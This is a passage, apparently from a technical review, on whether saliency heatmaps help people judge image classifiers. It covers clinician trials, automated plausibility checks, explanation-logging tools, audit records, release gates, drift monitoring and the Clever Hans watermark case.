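Kim and colleagues also asked participants which class the model had chosen. Participants answered correctly in 69.2 per cent of cases when the classifier was right and 53.6 per cent when it was wrong. Even for wrong predictions, then, the heatmaps gave people some information about the model's choice. They didn't show whether that choice was right, but a heatmap can be faithful without showing this.

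The study had no group without explanations, since the class names were hidden and that group would have had no basis for answering. The 71.2 per cent therefore can't show that people do better with heatmaps than without them. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticises *HIVE* for asking participants to give fine-grained ratings of vague concepts and for hiding the activation values that prototype models use. This criticism affects the prototype results more than the Grad-CAM ones. The prototype results still give some support to the worry that a prototype match may not look like a match to a person. For a model called ProtoTree, the correlation between the model's similarity scores and people's ratings of the same pairs was 0.06.

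### Clinicians deciding with a classifier

The largest experiment on joint decisions, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease was to be a cause. After two cases without AI, they saw six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps.

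| Condition | Change from the baseline of 73.0% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes heatmaps that marked irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in older patients. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team meant these errors to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice them.

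The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but heatmaps are unlikely to cancel the harm of a biased model. Their apparent benefit with the standard model, 1.5 points, is also small compared with the uncertainty.

Ud Din and colleagues collected a more recent set of 51 trials, nearly half of them from 2025. The table lists some of the larger or better controlled ones, as described in the review.

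| Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons | 25 brain MRIs, read alone, then with AI, then with AI and SmoothGrad | Accuracy 82.5%, then 87.7%, then 88.5% |
| 45 emergency physicians | Chest X-rays for COVID-19 in routine work, with AI and Grad-CAM | No change in diagnoses |
| 92 radiologists | 2,760 decisions, with or without heatmaps | No less reliance on wrong suggestions |
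| 28 clinicians | Breast cancer, with increasingly detailed AI output | Lower accuracy than with the simplest output |
| 16 orthopaedists | AI predictions with or without coloured saliency maps | No improvement in accuracy |

In the neurosurgery trial, nearly all of the gain came from the prediction. The further gain from adding the explanation was not significant, and 31 per cent of the changes surgeons made to their decisions after seeing it were for the worse. The emergency department is the most realistic setting, but its result is harder to interpret. The physicians kept to their diagnoses despite both the prediction and the heatmap, so the trial gives little evidence of what the heatmap alone would do. The radiologists saw heatmaps that the researchers had designed by hand, so the review excludes this trial from its 51 studies, and a faulty explainer can't be why the heatmaps failed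 to help.

The review's own tally looks much better for explanations, since 23 of the 34 studies that measured decisions directly found a positive effect. But the review cites the neurosurgery trial as one of the positive results, although the heatmap added almost nothing to the prediction. Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated 31 at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two found that they did, two found a harmful effect, and two had mixed or null results.

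The best current evidence suggests that showing doctors a heatmap with each prediction makes them little or no more accurate than showing them the prediction alone, and does not reliably protect them from the model's errors.

### How more trust can lower accuracy

A simple calculation shows how an explanation can raise trust and lower accuracy at once. Suppose a nurse either accepts or reverses a yes-or-no output. Let $m$ be the share of outputs that are right, $r$ the share of right outputs the nurse accepts, and $w$ the share of wrong outputs the nurse accepts. The accuracy of the joint decision is

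$$A=m\,r+(1-m)(1-w)$$

and an explanation that changes the nurse's behaviour changes the accuracy by

$$\Delta A=m\,\Delta r-(1-m)\,\Delta w$$

In the following invented example, the heatmap makes the nurse accept more of the classifier's outputs, both correct and wrong. The increase is larger for the wrong ones, which had looked doubtful without the heatmap.

| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Accuracy if the classifier is right 85% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 60% of the time |
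|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without heatmap | 90% | 40% | 85.5% | 78.0% |
| With heatmap | 95% | 75% | 84.5% | 67.0% |

When the classifier is 85 per cent accurate, the loss is one percentage point, which is too little for a small study to detect. If a new camera lowers the classifier's accuracy to 60 per cent, the loss from the same habit rises to 11 points.

The formula also shows why some positive results are weaker than they look. If the heatmap raised both acceptance rates by 5 points, accuracy with the better classifier would rise from 85.5 to 89.0 per cent, but only because the nurse would agree more often with a classifier that is usually right. The nurse would also catch fewer of its errors. A trial can reveal this only if it reports accuracy separately for right and wrong outputs.

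There is evidence for each part of this mechanism. *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, cites studies of mammography, lung nodules and chest X-rays in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions. An explainer produces a map for wrong outputs as well as right ones, and the map can look like a reason. In one small study in the review, concept scores and prototypes made six clinicians more confident in both wrong and right predictions. In another, ten clinicians followed the AI 86 per cent of the time even on cases it had deliberately been made to get wrong. An eye-tracking study cited in the review found that physicians did not look at heatmaps any more closely when the advice was unsafe.

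### Where explanations helped

Some studies do find that explanations help, and differences in study design often explain why results vary. The husky task is the clearest success. Its participants only had to work out the model's rule, they saw 15 examples, and the shortcut was outside the animal. Jabbour and colleagues also used a visible shortcut, but their clinicians had to diagnose patients and saw only three biased predictions, mixed with three standard ones. A developer who searches for shortcuts before release is in much the same position as the husky participants, while a nurse at a screening clinic is closer to Jabbour's clinicians.

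Other successful studies replaced the heatmap with a different kind of explanation. In one trial in the review, seeing similar past cases raised 16 clinicians' accuracy from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. In another, ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and made their trust depend more on whether the AI was right. Ud Din and colleagues think such formats work because they make doctors compare alternatives. That is plausible, but both trials were small. The largest study of an example-based method, with 118 participants, found that altered images showing what would change the prediction did better than LIME on trust and satisfaction. Its participants weren't experts, and their greater satisfaction doesn't show that they became more accurate.

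In one study of prostate MRI, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly, mainly because the heatmaps marked the wrong places. A companion study found no improvement in detecting lesions. In a third prostate MRI study, seven radiologists used interactive explanations based on clinical concepts and scored lesions more accurately. The studies differ in more than the type of explanation, so the use of clinical concepts may not fully explain the better result.

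Warnings may help too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made people less likely to adopt a biased AI's mistakes when they classified fictitious tissue samples. In Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed study, only participants who knew about possible shortcuts rejected a faulty model.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports the most impressive figure, but its design is weak. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, and they read about a quarter faster. But they had already seen every image once when they read with heatmaps, and no group read the images twice without them. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, a study of early diabetic eye disease, makes better comparisons.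 Six ophthalmologists graded images alone, with a prediction, and with a prediction plus boxes around the evidence, which separates the effect of the boxes from that of the prediction. The study is small, though, and three of the six were also authors.

### Limits of these designs

Most of the online tasks take only minutes. Colin and colleagues' tasks took 5 to 8 minutes, and Kim and colleagues' averaged between 7 and 14. A nurse who uses a classifier every day might learn when to distrust it, or might stop looking at the heatmaps. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians long enough to show whether either happens.

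Errors are also far more common in these experiments than in a working system. Half of the AI predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' cases came from a biased model, and half of the fox predictions were wrong. If a factory's classifier errs on one part in 200, an inspector may see hundreds of reasonable heatmaps before seeing one for a wrong prediction. People who expect errors in half the cases probably check more carefully than that inspector would.

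Studies with lay participants can test whether a heatmap conveys a model's rule, but not whether a dermatologist would recognise a misplaced heatmap. Testing professionals online doesn't fully solve this problem. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students read X-rays on their own devices, and both groups were less accurate than expected, apparently in part because of the viewing conditions. Experiments also tend to use one model per task. Colin and colleagues' ranking of explainers changed between tasks, and it might also have changed with a different model.

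### Do automatic scores predict usefulness?

User studies take time to design, so an automatic score that could replace them would be convenient. Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, tested whether one could, using photographs of faces. They ranked the pixels of ten faces with plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network by fixed rules. They revealed only the highest-ranked pixels, from 5 to 60 per cent of the image. The 62 participants said whether each face was happy or angry, or that they didn't know. The emotion classifier received the same masked images.

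People did best with Guided Backpropagation, then LRP, then plain gradients, and the differences were largest when about 15 per cent of the pixels were visible. The methods had no consistent ranking in the classifier's results, where plain gradients sometimes came first. Biessmann and Refiano conclude that automatic scores do not represent what matters to people.

Their human test also has a weakness. It measures how well people recognise a face from selected pixels, not whether they can understand or correct the classifier. Guided Backpropagation produces crisp outlines, which can stay almost unchanged in the randomisation test. These outlines probably show a smile well whether or not the classifier used them. Including an edge detector as a control would have helped to settle this.

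Colin and colleagues provide better evidence, because their participants had to learn the model's behaviour. They compared each method's usefulness with its deletion score and found that the relationship was weak and, if anything, negative. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores. Kim and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between participants' confidence in a prediction and how well the heatmap located the object.

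These results mean that a good deletion score can't substitute for evidence about users, but they don't show that faithfulness is unimportant. The score depends on what replaces the deleted pixels, so a poor match with human results may partly reflect a poor measure of faithfulness. People can also use an unfaithful heatmap with confidence and learn the wrong rule from it.

### A program in place of the human judge

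An automatic plausibility check would replace the person who looks at an explanation and decides whether it makes sense. *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues, 2024) presents TOWER as the first such tool, though TOWER works only for text classifiers. It takes the words that LIME marks as important and uses word embeddings to measure how closely each is related in meaning to the name of the predicted class. Word embeddings represent words as vectors so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. If a classifier assigns an email to "Christianity" because of the word "posting", the relation is weak, and TOWER should label the prediction untrustworthy. If the embeddings are inconclusive, it labels the prediction "undefined".

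Cho and colleagues chose TOWER's settings using about 1,600 models, many of them trained on text with deliberate faults. When they planted a shortcut by adding an irrelevant sentence to every training text in a class, TOWER's trustworthiness ratings fell, as they had hoped.

The comparison with people went badly. Three of the researchers labelled 328 explanations of correct predictions by hand, 293 as trustworthy, 21 as untrustworthy and 14 as undefined.

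| Verdict | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Untrustworthy | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

Precision is the share of TOWER's verdicts that matched the human label, recall is the share of the human labels that TOWER found, and F1 combines the two. TOWER flagged roughly 70 explanations as untrustworthy, about 10 of them correctly, and missed the other 11 untrustworthy ones. It agreed with the human labels in 130 cases, or 40 per cent. A program that always answered "trustworthy" would have agreed in 89 per cent but found none of the untrustworthy explanations. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 21 untrustworthy examples. The labellers also knew how the tool worked.

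About half of the clear disagreements came from reviews with the classes "positive" and "negative", which are such general names that few words are closely related to them. Cho and colleagues suggest comparing the words with a fuller description of each class and considering context, since "good" means something else after "not".

A version of TOWER for images would need another model to name what a heatmap marks, and that model would also make errors. Even a perfect version would miss the same problems that a human reviewer misses. People expect to see huskies in snow, so it might well approve the shortcut that Colin and colleagues' participants discovered. TOWER also assumes that the explanation it receives is faithful. The misleading heatmap of the skin image marks only the lesion, so a similar check would find a lesion in a picture classified as malignant and let it pass.

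## Software for testing and logging explanations in production

A company that retrains its skin classifier every month has to test the explanations of each version, keep the results, and be able to recreate a heatmap when an auditor asks for it. Open-source tools can do most of these jobs, but the company still has to connect the tools and record settings that some of them don't save automatically.

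### The tools

The Captum library computes explanations for models written in PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks. The project's page, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, lists plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, occlusion and TCAV, along with infidelity and sensitivity metrics for scoring explanations. RISE is not on the list, so a team that wants it has to find or write another implementation. Version 0.9.0 was released on 17 April 2026, about a year after the previous release, according to the *captum* page on the package index piwheels. The project has retired Captum Insights, its visual browser for explanations, so reviewers need another way to view the heatmaps.

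Seldon's Alibi is better suited to TensorFlow models. Seldon offers Integrated Gradients only for those models and does not list Grad-CAM. For images, Alibi also has anchors, a method that looks for a set of superpixels that nearly guarantees the prediction whatever the rest of the image shows. The latest version, 0.9.6, dates from April 2024, according to Seldon's release notes (2024).

Alibi is also no longer open source in the usual sense. Seldon's *Licensing FAQs* states that releases since 22 January 2024 carry the Business Source License, which makes the code public but restricts its use. Development, testing and staging are free, so a company could use Alibi in a release gate without paying. Using it on a model in production, for example to explain live predictions, requires a paid subscription, except at some non-profit educational institutions. Each release becomes open source after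 four years, so version 0.9.6 will become open source in April 2028.

The third library, AI Explainability 360 (AIX360) from IBM, lets users install only the algorithms they need. Its current version, 0.3.0, is the oldest of the three. Safety CLI, a service that tracks vulnerable packages, dates it to July 2023 and lists no known vulnerabilities. An old library can still compute correct heatmaps, and no upgrade will change them, which is a small advantage. But it may stop working with newer versions of Python or the model's framework.

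Quantus scores heatmaps that other libraries have computed. It has more than 35 metrics for PyTorch and TensorFlow models, including the Smooth and Efficient versions of the randomisation test from Hedström and colleagues. Its *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* groups the metrics into faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic metrics. They include Pixel-Flipping, which is closely related to the deletion score. The documentation uses the fill as an example of how changing a single setting can change the ranking of explanation methods. The latest version listed on the download tracker pepy.tech is 0.6.0, from July 2025. Because the code is still changing, the developers ask users to note which version they used, and a log should also include the version.

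MLflow is a tracker that stores the parameters, scores and files of each training run and gives every registered model a version number. According to its documentation, its built-in explanation function runs Kernel SHAP and saves the values with a bar chart of the features. This is useful for a table with 12 columns, but not for an image with 150,528 numbers. MLflow's *SHAP Integration* demonstrates the function on census data. A handbook from Packt describes the built-in functions as too limited for complex deep-learning models. It recommends saving explanations as ordinary files attached to a run, and packaging the explainer as a model with its own version number. The handbook covers an older version of MLflow, but both workarounds should suit heatmaps because they don't depend on the type of data.

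A scheduler such as Apache Airflow starts the training, testing and scoring jobs in the right order, and a data-versioning tool such as Oxen saves each version of the image collection so that later runs can recover it. Frischknecht-Gruber, Denzel and colleagues (2024), in *AI Assessment in Practice*, combine both with MLflow, Captum, Alibi and AIX360 in a certification pipeline. They observe that developers have built these toolboxes largely apart from regulation and certification, so it's unclear how suitable they are for showing compliance.

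| Tool | Latest release | Use with images | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | 0.9.0, April 2026 | Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and others | PyTorch only; RISE not listed |
| Alibi | 0.9.6, April 2024 | Anchors; Integrated Gradients for TensorFlow | Paid licence in production; no Grad-CAM |
| AIX360 | 0.3.0, July 2023 | Depends on the algorithms installed | No release for three years |
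| Quantus | 0.6.0, July 2025 | Scores heatmaps from other libraries | Results depend on settings such as the fill |

Monitoring products track a model after release. Chung and Binda developed one for image models, Obz AI, because they found that existing products either focused on tables and text or offered few explanations for images. *Explain and Monitor Deep Learning Models for Computer Vision using Obz AI* (Chung and Binda, 2025) describes a Python library that runs beside the classifier, a server that stores the results, and a web dashboard. The library computes attention maps for vision transformers and uses Captum for other heatmaps. It scores the maps for fidelity, by altering the image and recording the model's response, and for compactness, which is meant to indicate how easily a person can interpret them.

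Obz AI also looks for unusual images. It measures properties such as mean brightness and variance, learns how they are distributed in reference images, and flags new images that deviate from that distribution. It can instead compare features from a vision-language model. Chung and Binda demonstrate the system on everyday photographs and on 854 CT images of lung nodules, which is evidence that one product can combine these jobs. They do not report how many faults it detects or how many false alarms it raises.

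### What a pipeline has to add

*Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues, 2023) lists requirements drawn from interviews and a workshop with partners in industries such as mining, paper and electronics. Most are ordinary MLOps requirements, such as tracking the origin and version of the data, the preprocessing steps, the training software and the test-set scores. The explanation requirements build on these, and Faubel and colleagues note that a team has to meet most of the ordinary ones first.

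| Group | Main requirements | Example for the skin classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Post-hoc explainers and models that explain themselves | Grad-CAM now, perhaps a concept bottleneck model later |
| Traceability | Track the explainers used with each model and the explanations they generate | Find every heatmap that version 4.2 produced |
| Review | Show explanations in the tools that experts already use to check data | A dermatologist sees the heatmap while correcting labels |
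| Feedback | Let users comment on explanations, and compare explainers and models on the same data | Show the old and the new version's heatmaps side by side |
| Monitoring | Track the completeness, stability, fidelity and relevance of explanations | Raise an alarm if stability falls |

The list is a good starting point, but a provider could satisfy it and still be unable to regenerate a heatmap. It requires the system to track which explainer each model uses, but not the explainer's layer, fill or seed. The monitoring group also doesn't fit every explainer. For example, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values satisfy completeness, but Grad-CAM does not. Fidelity, which the list describes as how closely the explanation approximates the model's prediction, suits LIME's fitted model better than a heatmap, which makes no prediction. The list sets no pass marks for any of the four monitoring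 measures.

Faubel and colleagues had not yet built the whole architecture. Their feedback component was a prototype that could not take comments on explanations, and an image-classification system in the electronics industry still had no automatic retraining, alerts or data monitoring. So the list shows what practitioners thought they needed in 2023, but not whether a pipeline with all these parts leads to better decisions.

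### A log record for auditors

An auditor who wants to know what an operator saw on a particular day needs to regenerate the heatmap and compare it with the stored one. The following record would let the auditor do this for the skin classifier.

| Field | Content | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Image reference | Location and hash of the exact file the system received | The heatmap belongs to this image and no other |
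| Weights hash | Hash of the file with the model's weights | Somebody can attach the label "version 4.2" to a different file |
| Preprocessing version | Code version, resizing method, scaling constants | Another way of resizing changes the pixels |
| Explained class | "Malignant", with the scores for all classes, and whether the explainer used the logit or the probability | Most methods give a different map for each class |
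| Explainer version | Captum 0.9.0, Grad-CAM | An upgrade can change the result |
| Layer | Name of the convolutional layer | It sets the resolution and the content of the map |
| Fill | Colour or blur width, and the stage at which it applies; for Integrated Gradients, the baseline | A fill of zero can mean black or grey |
| Seed | Random seed and number of samples; empty for Grad-CAM | LIME and RISE differ from run to run |
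| Raw map | Values before smoothing, rescaling and colouring | Rescaling hides whether the map was nearly blank |
| Test scores | The version's scores at release, with the scoring library's version | They show how well the explainer did on this model |
| Reviewer verdict | Who looked at the heatmap, when, and what they decided | An investigation needs the human decision too |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. It lets the auditor confirm that nobody has replaced the weights or the image. It cannot restore either, so the company must also keep the files.

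The auditor retrieves the image and the weights, checks both hashes, runs the recorded preprocessing and computes the class scores. If the scores don't match the logged ones, there is an error in the record or the software, and the auditor should find it before examining the heatmap. If they match, the auditor runs the explainer and compares the new raw map with the stored one. The maps may differ slightly because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. The protocol should therefore state a tolerance, such as 0.1 per cent of the map's largest value, and the company should store the complete software environment with the model.

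The tools fill in only some of these fields. According to Seldon, an Alibi explanation includes the explainer's name and settings, which a program can write straight to the log. In Captum's examples, the library returns the attributions and, for some methods, an estimate of the numerical error, so the team has to save the settings separately. The examples also fix the random seeds to make the results repeatable. Obz AI logs the prediction, the image, the heatmaps and the image features, but Chung and Binda's description doesn't mention the layer, the fill or the seed.

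### Storage and computation

Suppose a system makes a million predictions a day. The AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to store the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, which the table counts as 183 days.

| Data stored for each prediction | Size | Per day | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 by 14 map, 2 bytes a value | 392 bytes | 0.39 GB | 72 GB |
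| 4,000 RISE scores, 4 bytes each | 16,000 bytes | 16 GB | 2.9 TB |
| 224 by 224 colour image, uncompressed | 150,528 bytes | 151 GB | 27.5 TB |
| 224 by 224 map, 4 bytes a value | 200,704 bytes | 201 GB | 36.7 TB |

The large heatmap takes 512 times as much space as the small one. If the large one is a Grad-CAM map interpolated from 14 by 14 cells, the extra space adds no information about the model, so logging the small map and the interpolation method is enough. RISE has no small map to interpolate from, but its heatmap is a weighted sum of masks that can be recreated from the seed. With the seed and the 4,000 scores, an auditor can rebuild the heatmap without running the classifier again.

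Images need far more space than small heatmaps. A clinic's original photographs may take 3 megabytes each, or 3 terabytes a day for a million images. Storing only the resized image takes much less space and is enough to regenerate the heatmap, but an auditor then can't check the preprocessing. A compressed copy can also give slightly different scores from the file the model received.

The difference in computation is even larger. Suppose one graphics processor (GPU) can run 2,000 forward passes a second for this classifier. The predictions then take 500 seconds a day. Live systems usually switch off the records needed for gradients, so Grad-CAM may have to repeat the forward pass before the backward pass. Even if the backward pass covered the whole network and took as long as two forward passes, explaining every prediction would add only 25 minutes of GPU time a day. RISE with 4,000 masks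 needs four billion forward passes a day, or about 23 days of GPU time. The company would need 24 GPUs running around the clock, or 47 with 8,000 masks.

Few companies would pay to run RISE on every prediction, and they don't have to. Running it on a random 0.1 per cent of predictions, or 1,000 images a day, takes about 33 minutes. A random sample shows the explainer's normal behaviour but contains few classifier errors, about five a day if the classifier is wrong once in 200 predictions. The company could also select predictions that an operator overruled, as long as it keeps them separate from the random sample, because they would distort any average. For all other predictions, the log record lets somebody run RISE later if a patient complains. If the live system shows the operator Grad-CAM heatmaps, the company should store them for every prediction, because they may have influenced the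 decision.

### Privacy of the stored images

A photograph of a mole is health data, and an image from a factory camera may show a worker's face. European data protection law limits how long an organisation may keep personal data and, in some circumstances, gives people a right to have it erased. The record above makes both requirements harder to meet, because the image must be kept to regenerate the heatmap.

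A face or tattoo in a stored image can still identify the patient after the name is removed. Blurring the face in the stored copy changes the input, so the regenerated heatmap may differ from the original. Detailed heatmaps, such as the outlines from Guided Backpropagation, can also reveal the image. A 14 by 14 map reveals much less, but it still belongs to the patient's record if it carries the same identifier.

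A reasonable compromise is to keep the images for a fixed period, long enough for complaints and investigations, then delete them but keep the hashes, scores, settings and small maps for longer. After that, the auditor can still read what the system showed but can no longer verify it. The release tests need a permanent set of images, which the company should collect with permission for that use.

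Obz AI gives each project a private storage area and is designed so that customers can move the software to their own servers. Users can delete data and logs from the dashboard, which helps a company meet erasure requests but could also let someone remove evidence of a mistake. A company that relies on the logs for an audit should restrict deletion to a few people and keep a separate record of who deleted what and why.

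### A release gate

A release gate compares the new model version with the current one and blocks it if the explanations have become too much worse. The difficulty is that scores vary from image to image. Suppose the team measures the deletion score, for which lower is better, on 500 images and finds a standard deviation of 0.25. The 95 per cent interval around the mean is

$$\pm\,1.96\times\frac{0.25}{\sqrt{500}}\approx\pm\,0.022$$

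If the team tests the old version on 500 images and the new version on a different 500, both means are uncertain, and the interval for their difference widens to ±0.031. A rise in the mean from 0.30 to 0.32 is then not enough to conclude that the new version is worse, because the true change could be anywhere from an improvement of 0.011 to a deterioration of 0.051.

Much of this variation comes from the images. A large, isolated lesion may get a low deletion score with both versions, and a faint one a high score with both. If the team scores both versions on the same images and averages the differences, this shared part cancels out. With the same standard deviation $s$ for both versions and a correlation $\rho$ between their scores, the interval for the mean difference is

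$$\pm\,1.96\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

| Correlation between the versions' scores | Interval with 500 shared images |
|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.031 |
| 0.5 | ±0.022 |
| 0.8 | ±0.014 |
| 0.9 | ±0.010 |

If the two versions' scores on the same 500 images have a correlation of 0.8, a rise of 0.02 is clearly distinguishable from no change. With separate samples, the team would need 2,500 images per version for the same precision. Detecting a change of 0.02 with 500 shared images requires a correlation above about 0.58. The team can calculate the correlation from the scores of its last two versions, and it may be low if retraining has changed what the classifier relies on.

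It is better to set the largest acceptable deterioration in advance, say 0.03, and pass a version only if the whole interval stays below it. If a gate instead blocks only statistically significant deterioration, a version is easier to pass with a small test, because a test on 20 images will rarely show a significant change. With the 0.03 limit, a measured rise of 0.010 with an interval of ±0.014 passes, since the worst plausible value is 0.024. The same rise measured on separate samples, with an interval of ±0.031, could be as large as 0.041, so the version does not pass until the team has tested more images.

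The two versions may react differently to the fill, so the gate should calculate the gap between the heatmap's score and the score for random removal on each image, then compare the versions by that gap. The interval only has to cover variation between images here, because the gate tests one finished model, not the training procedure that produced it.

A gate with many checks will often fail by chance. If a team tests four scores for each of nine classes, and each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84 per cent if the checks are independent. Each class would also have only about 55 of the 500 images, which widens the interval for a single mean to ±0.066. It makes more sense to let only one or two scores block a release and to treat the others as information for the developers. If the team uses the same images for years, the developers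 may gradually choose settings that work well on those images in particular. When the team replaces the images, it should also score the current version on the new set, so that the next comparison still uses the same images for both versions.

A failed gate means that the heatmaps describe the new model less well by this test. The new model may still be more accurate, and a different explainer might solve the problem. A version can also pass while relying more on rulers than the old one did, if its heatmaps mark the rulers faithfully. If the team already suspects that the model relies on rulers, it should also paste a ruler onto the test images and measure how much the malignancy score rises, which requires no heatmap.

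*AssuranceOps*, from the classification and assurance company DNV, argues that reliable training, deployment and monitoring don't show that a system is suitable for its purpose. A company also has to state a claim about the system, link it to evidence, and check after each change whether the evidence still holds. In one example, about a vision model on an autonomous ship, the claim "The ship can navigate safely in fog" needs evidence gathered in poor visibility. Similarly, a release test on 500 photographs supports a claim only about the kinds of camera that took them.

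### Watching heatmaps over time

After release, a company can also monitor whether the heatmaps change. *MLOps Spanning Whole Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) lists model explanation as one of five monitoring tasks, alongside drift detection and system logging. Faubel and colleagues mention drift detectors that rely on explanations, citing a study of emergency admissions during the COVID-19 pandemic, but admissions data are much easier to summarise than heatmaps. Obz AI stores heatmaps and displays them for individual images, but as Chung and Binda describe it, its outlier detection uses image features, not the heatmaps.

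A simple monitor reduces each heatmap to a few numbers, such as the border share. This is the percentage of the heatmap's total that falls on the outermost cells, where photographers tend to place rulers. Suppose the border share averages 20 per cent in the reference period, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and later rises to 23 per cent. With 2,000 images from each period, the standard error of the difference is about 0.5 points, so the rise is very unlikely to be chance. With a million predictions a day, even a day-to-day rise of 0.05 points would be statistically significant, though too small to matter. The alarm should therefore require a minimum size of change as well as statistical significance.

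Averages can hide a small group of unusual heatmaps. If 1 per cent of the images suddenly had a border share of 80 per cent, the mean would rise by only 0.6 points. Software that groups similar heatmaps across a whole dataset could reveal such a group. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) presents three programs: Zennit computes the heatmaps, CoRelAy analyses them together, and ViRelAy displays the results. A person still has to look at each group and decide whether it shows a shortcut.

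The log record quickly shows whether an alarm followed a change to the model, the preprocessing or the explainer. If it did not, the mix of predictions may have changed. Suppose heatmaps for "malignant" have an average border share of 35 per cent and those for "benign" 15 per cent. If the proportion of malignant predictions rises from 10 to 25 per cent, the overall average rises from 17 to 20 per cent, even though the heatmaps for each class have not changed. Tracking the average separately for each class would prevent such a shift in the mix from triggering the alarm.

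If the model and the explainer are fixed, the heatmap depends only on the image, apart from random sampling. A lasting change in the heatmaps therefore means that the images have changed. Monitoring the images directly would often detect this too, but it would also pick up changes that the model ignores. The best argument for monitoring heatmaps as well is that a faithful heatmap responds mainly to changes that affect the model.

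Heatmaps can't reveal a change in the correct answers. Faubel and colleagues distinguish data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and correct outputs that the model learned. If dermatologists revise their criteria for malignancy, the same photographs get the same heatmaps as before, but more of the predictions are wrong. A monitor that tracks heatmaps also raises no alert if they were uninformative from the start. The CNN in Jia and colleagues' wafer study produced heatmaps with nearly the same blob for every wafer, so it would probably have looked very stable.

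The company therefore can't tell from an alarm whether the classifier has become less accurate, or whether the heatmaps were faithful before or after the change. To find out, it has to sample images from both periods, have dermatologists label them without seeing the model's output, and compare the classifier's accuracy on the two samples. A removal test on the same samples would then show whether the explainer still works on the new images.

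## Case reports from vision pipelines and certification trials

Published case reports show how explanation methods perform on real data, where researchers haven't planted a shortcut and don't know the correct heatmap. In the most convincing reports, researchers used a heatmap to identify a feature the classifier might depend on, then edited images to test whether it did. Reports on pipelines and certification trials describe the software in more detail than the explanations it produced.

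### A watermark on horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a CNN pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises many small local patterns as one long vector and classifies it with a linear model. The researchers scored both by average precision, which is high when a model ranks photographs that contain the object above those that don't. For horses, the CNN scored 81.6 per cent and the Fisher vector model 80.5 per cent. The CNN was 12 points ahead over all 20 classes, so the near tie was slightly suspicious, although the two models also tied on chairs and sofas.

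The researchers computed heatmaps for both models with layer-wise relevance propagation. The CNN's heatmap marked the horse and its rider, but the Fisher vector model's marked the lower left corner, which contained a copyright watermark. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the benchmark had one, and nobody had noticed. The watermark appeared in both the training and test photographs, so relying on it raised a model's test score.

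To confirm the finding, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited photographs. When they removed the watermark from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the CNN's output hardly changed. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse. The first edit showed that the model needed the watermark to recognise that horse, and the second showed that the model could answer "horse" when there was no horse in the picture. Edits to individual photographs don't measure how often the watermark decides the answer. The model must also have used other features, since four-fifths of the horse photographs had no watermark. Many of those came from riding competitions, and their heatmaps marked the hurdles.

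The CNN had also learned a shortcut, using the padding around photographs to identify aeroplanes. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded oblong photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. Around an aeroplane, this padding is usually plain blue sky. The researchers missed the shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

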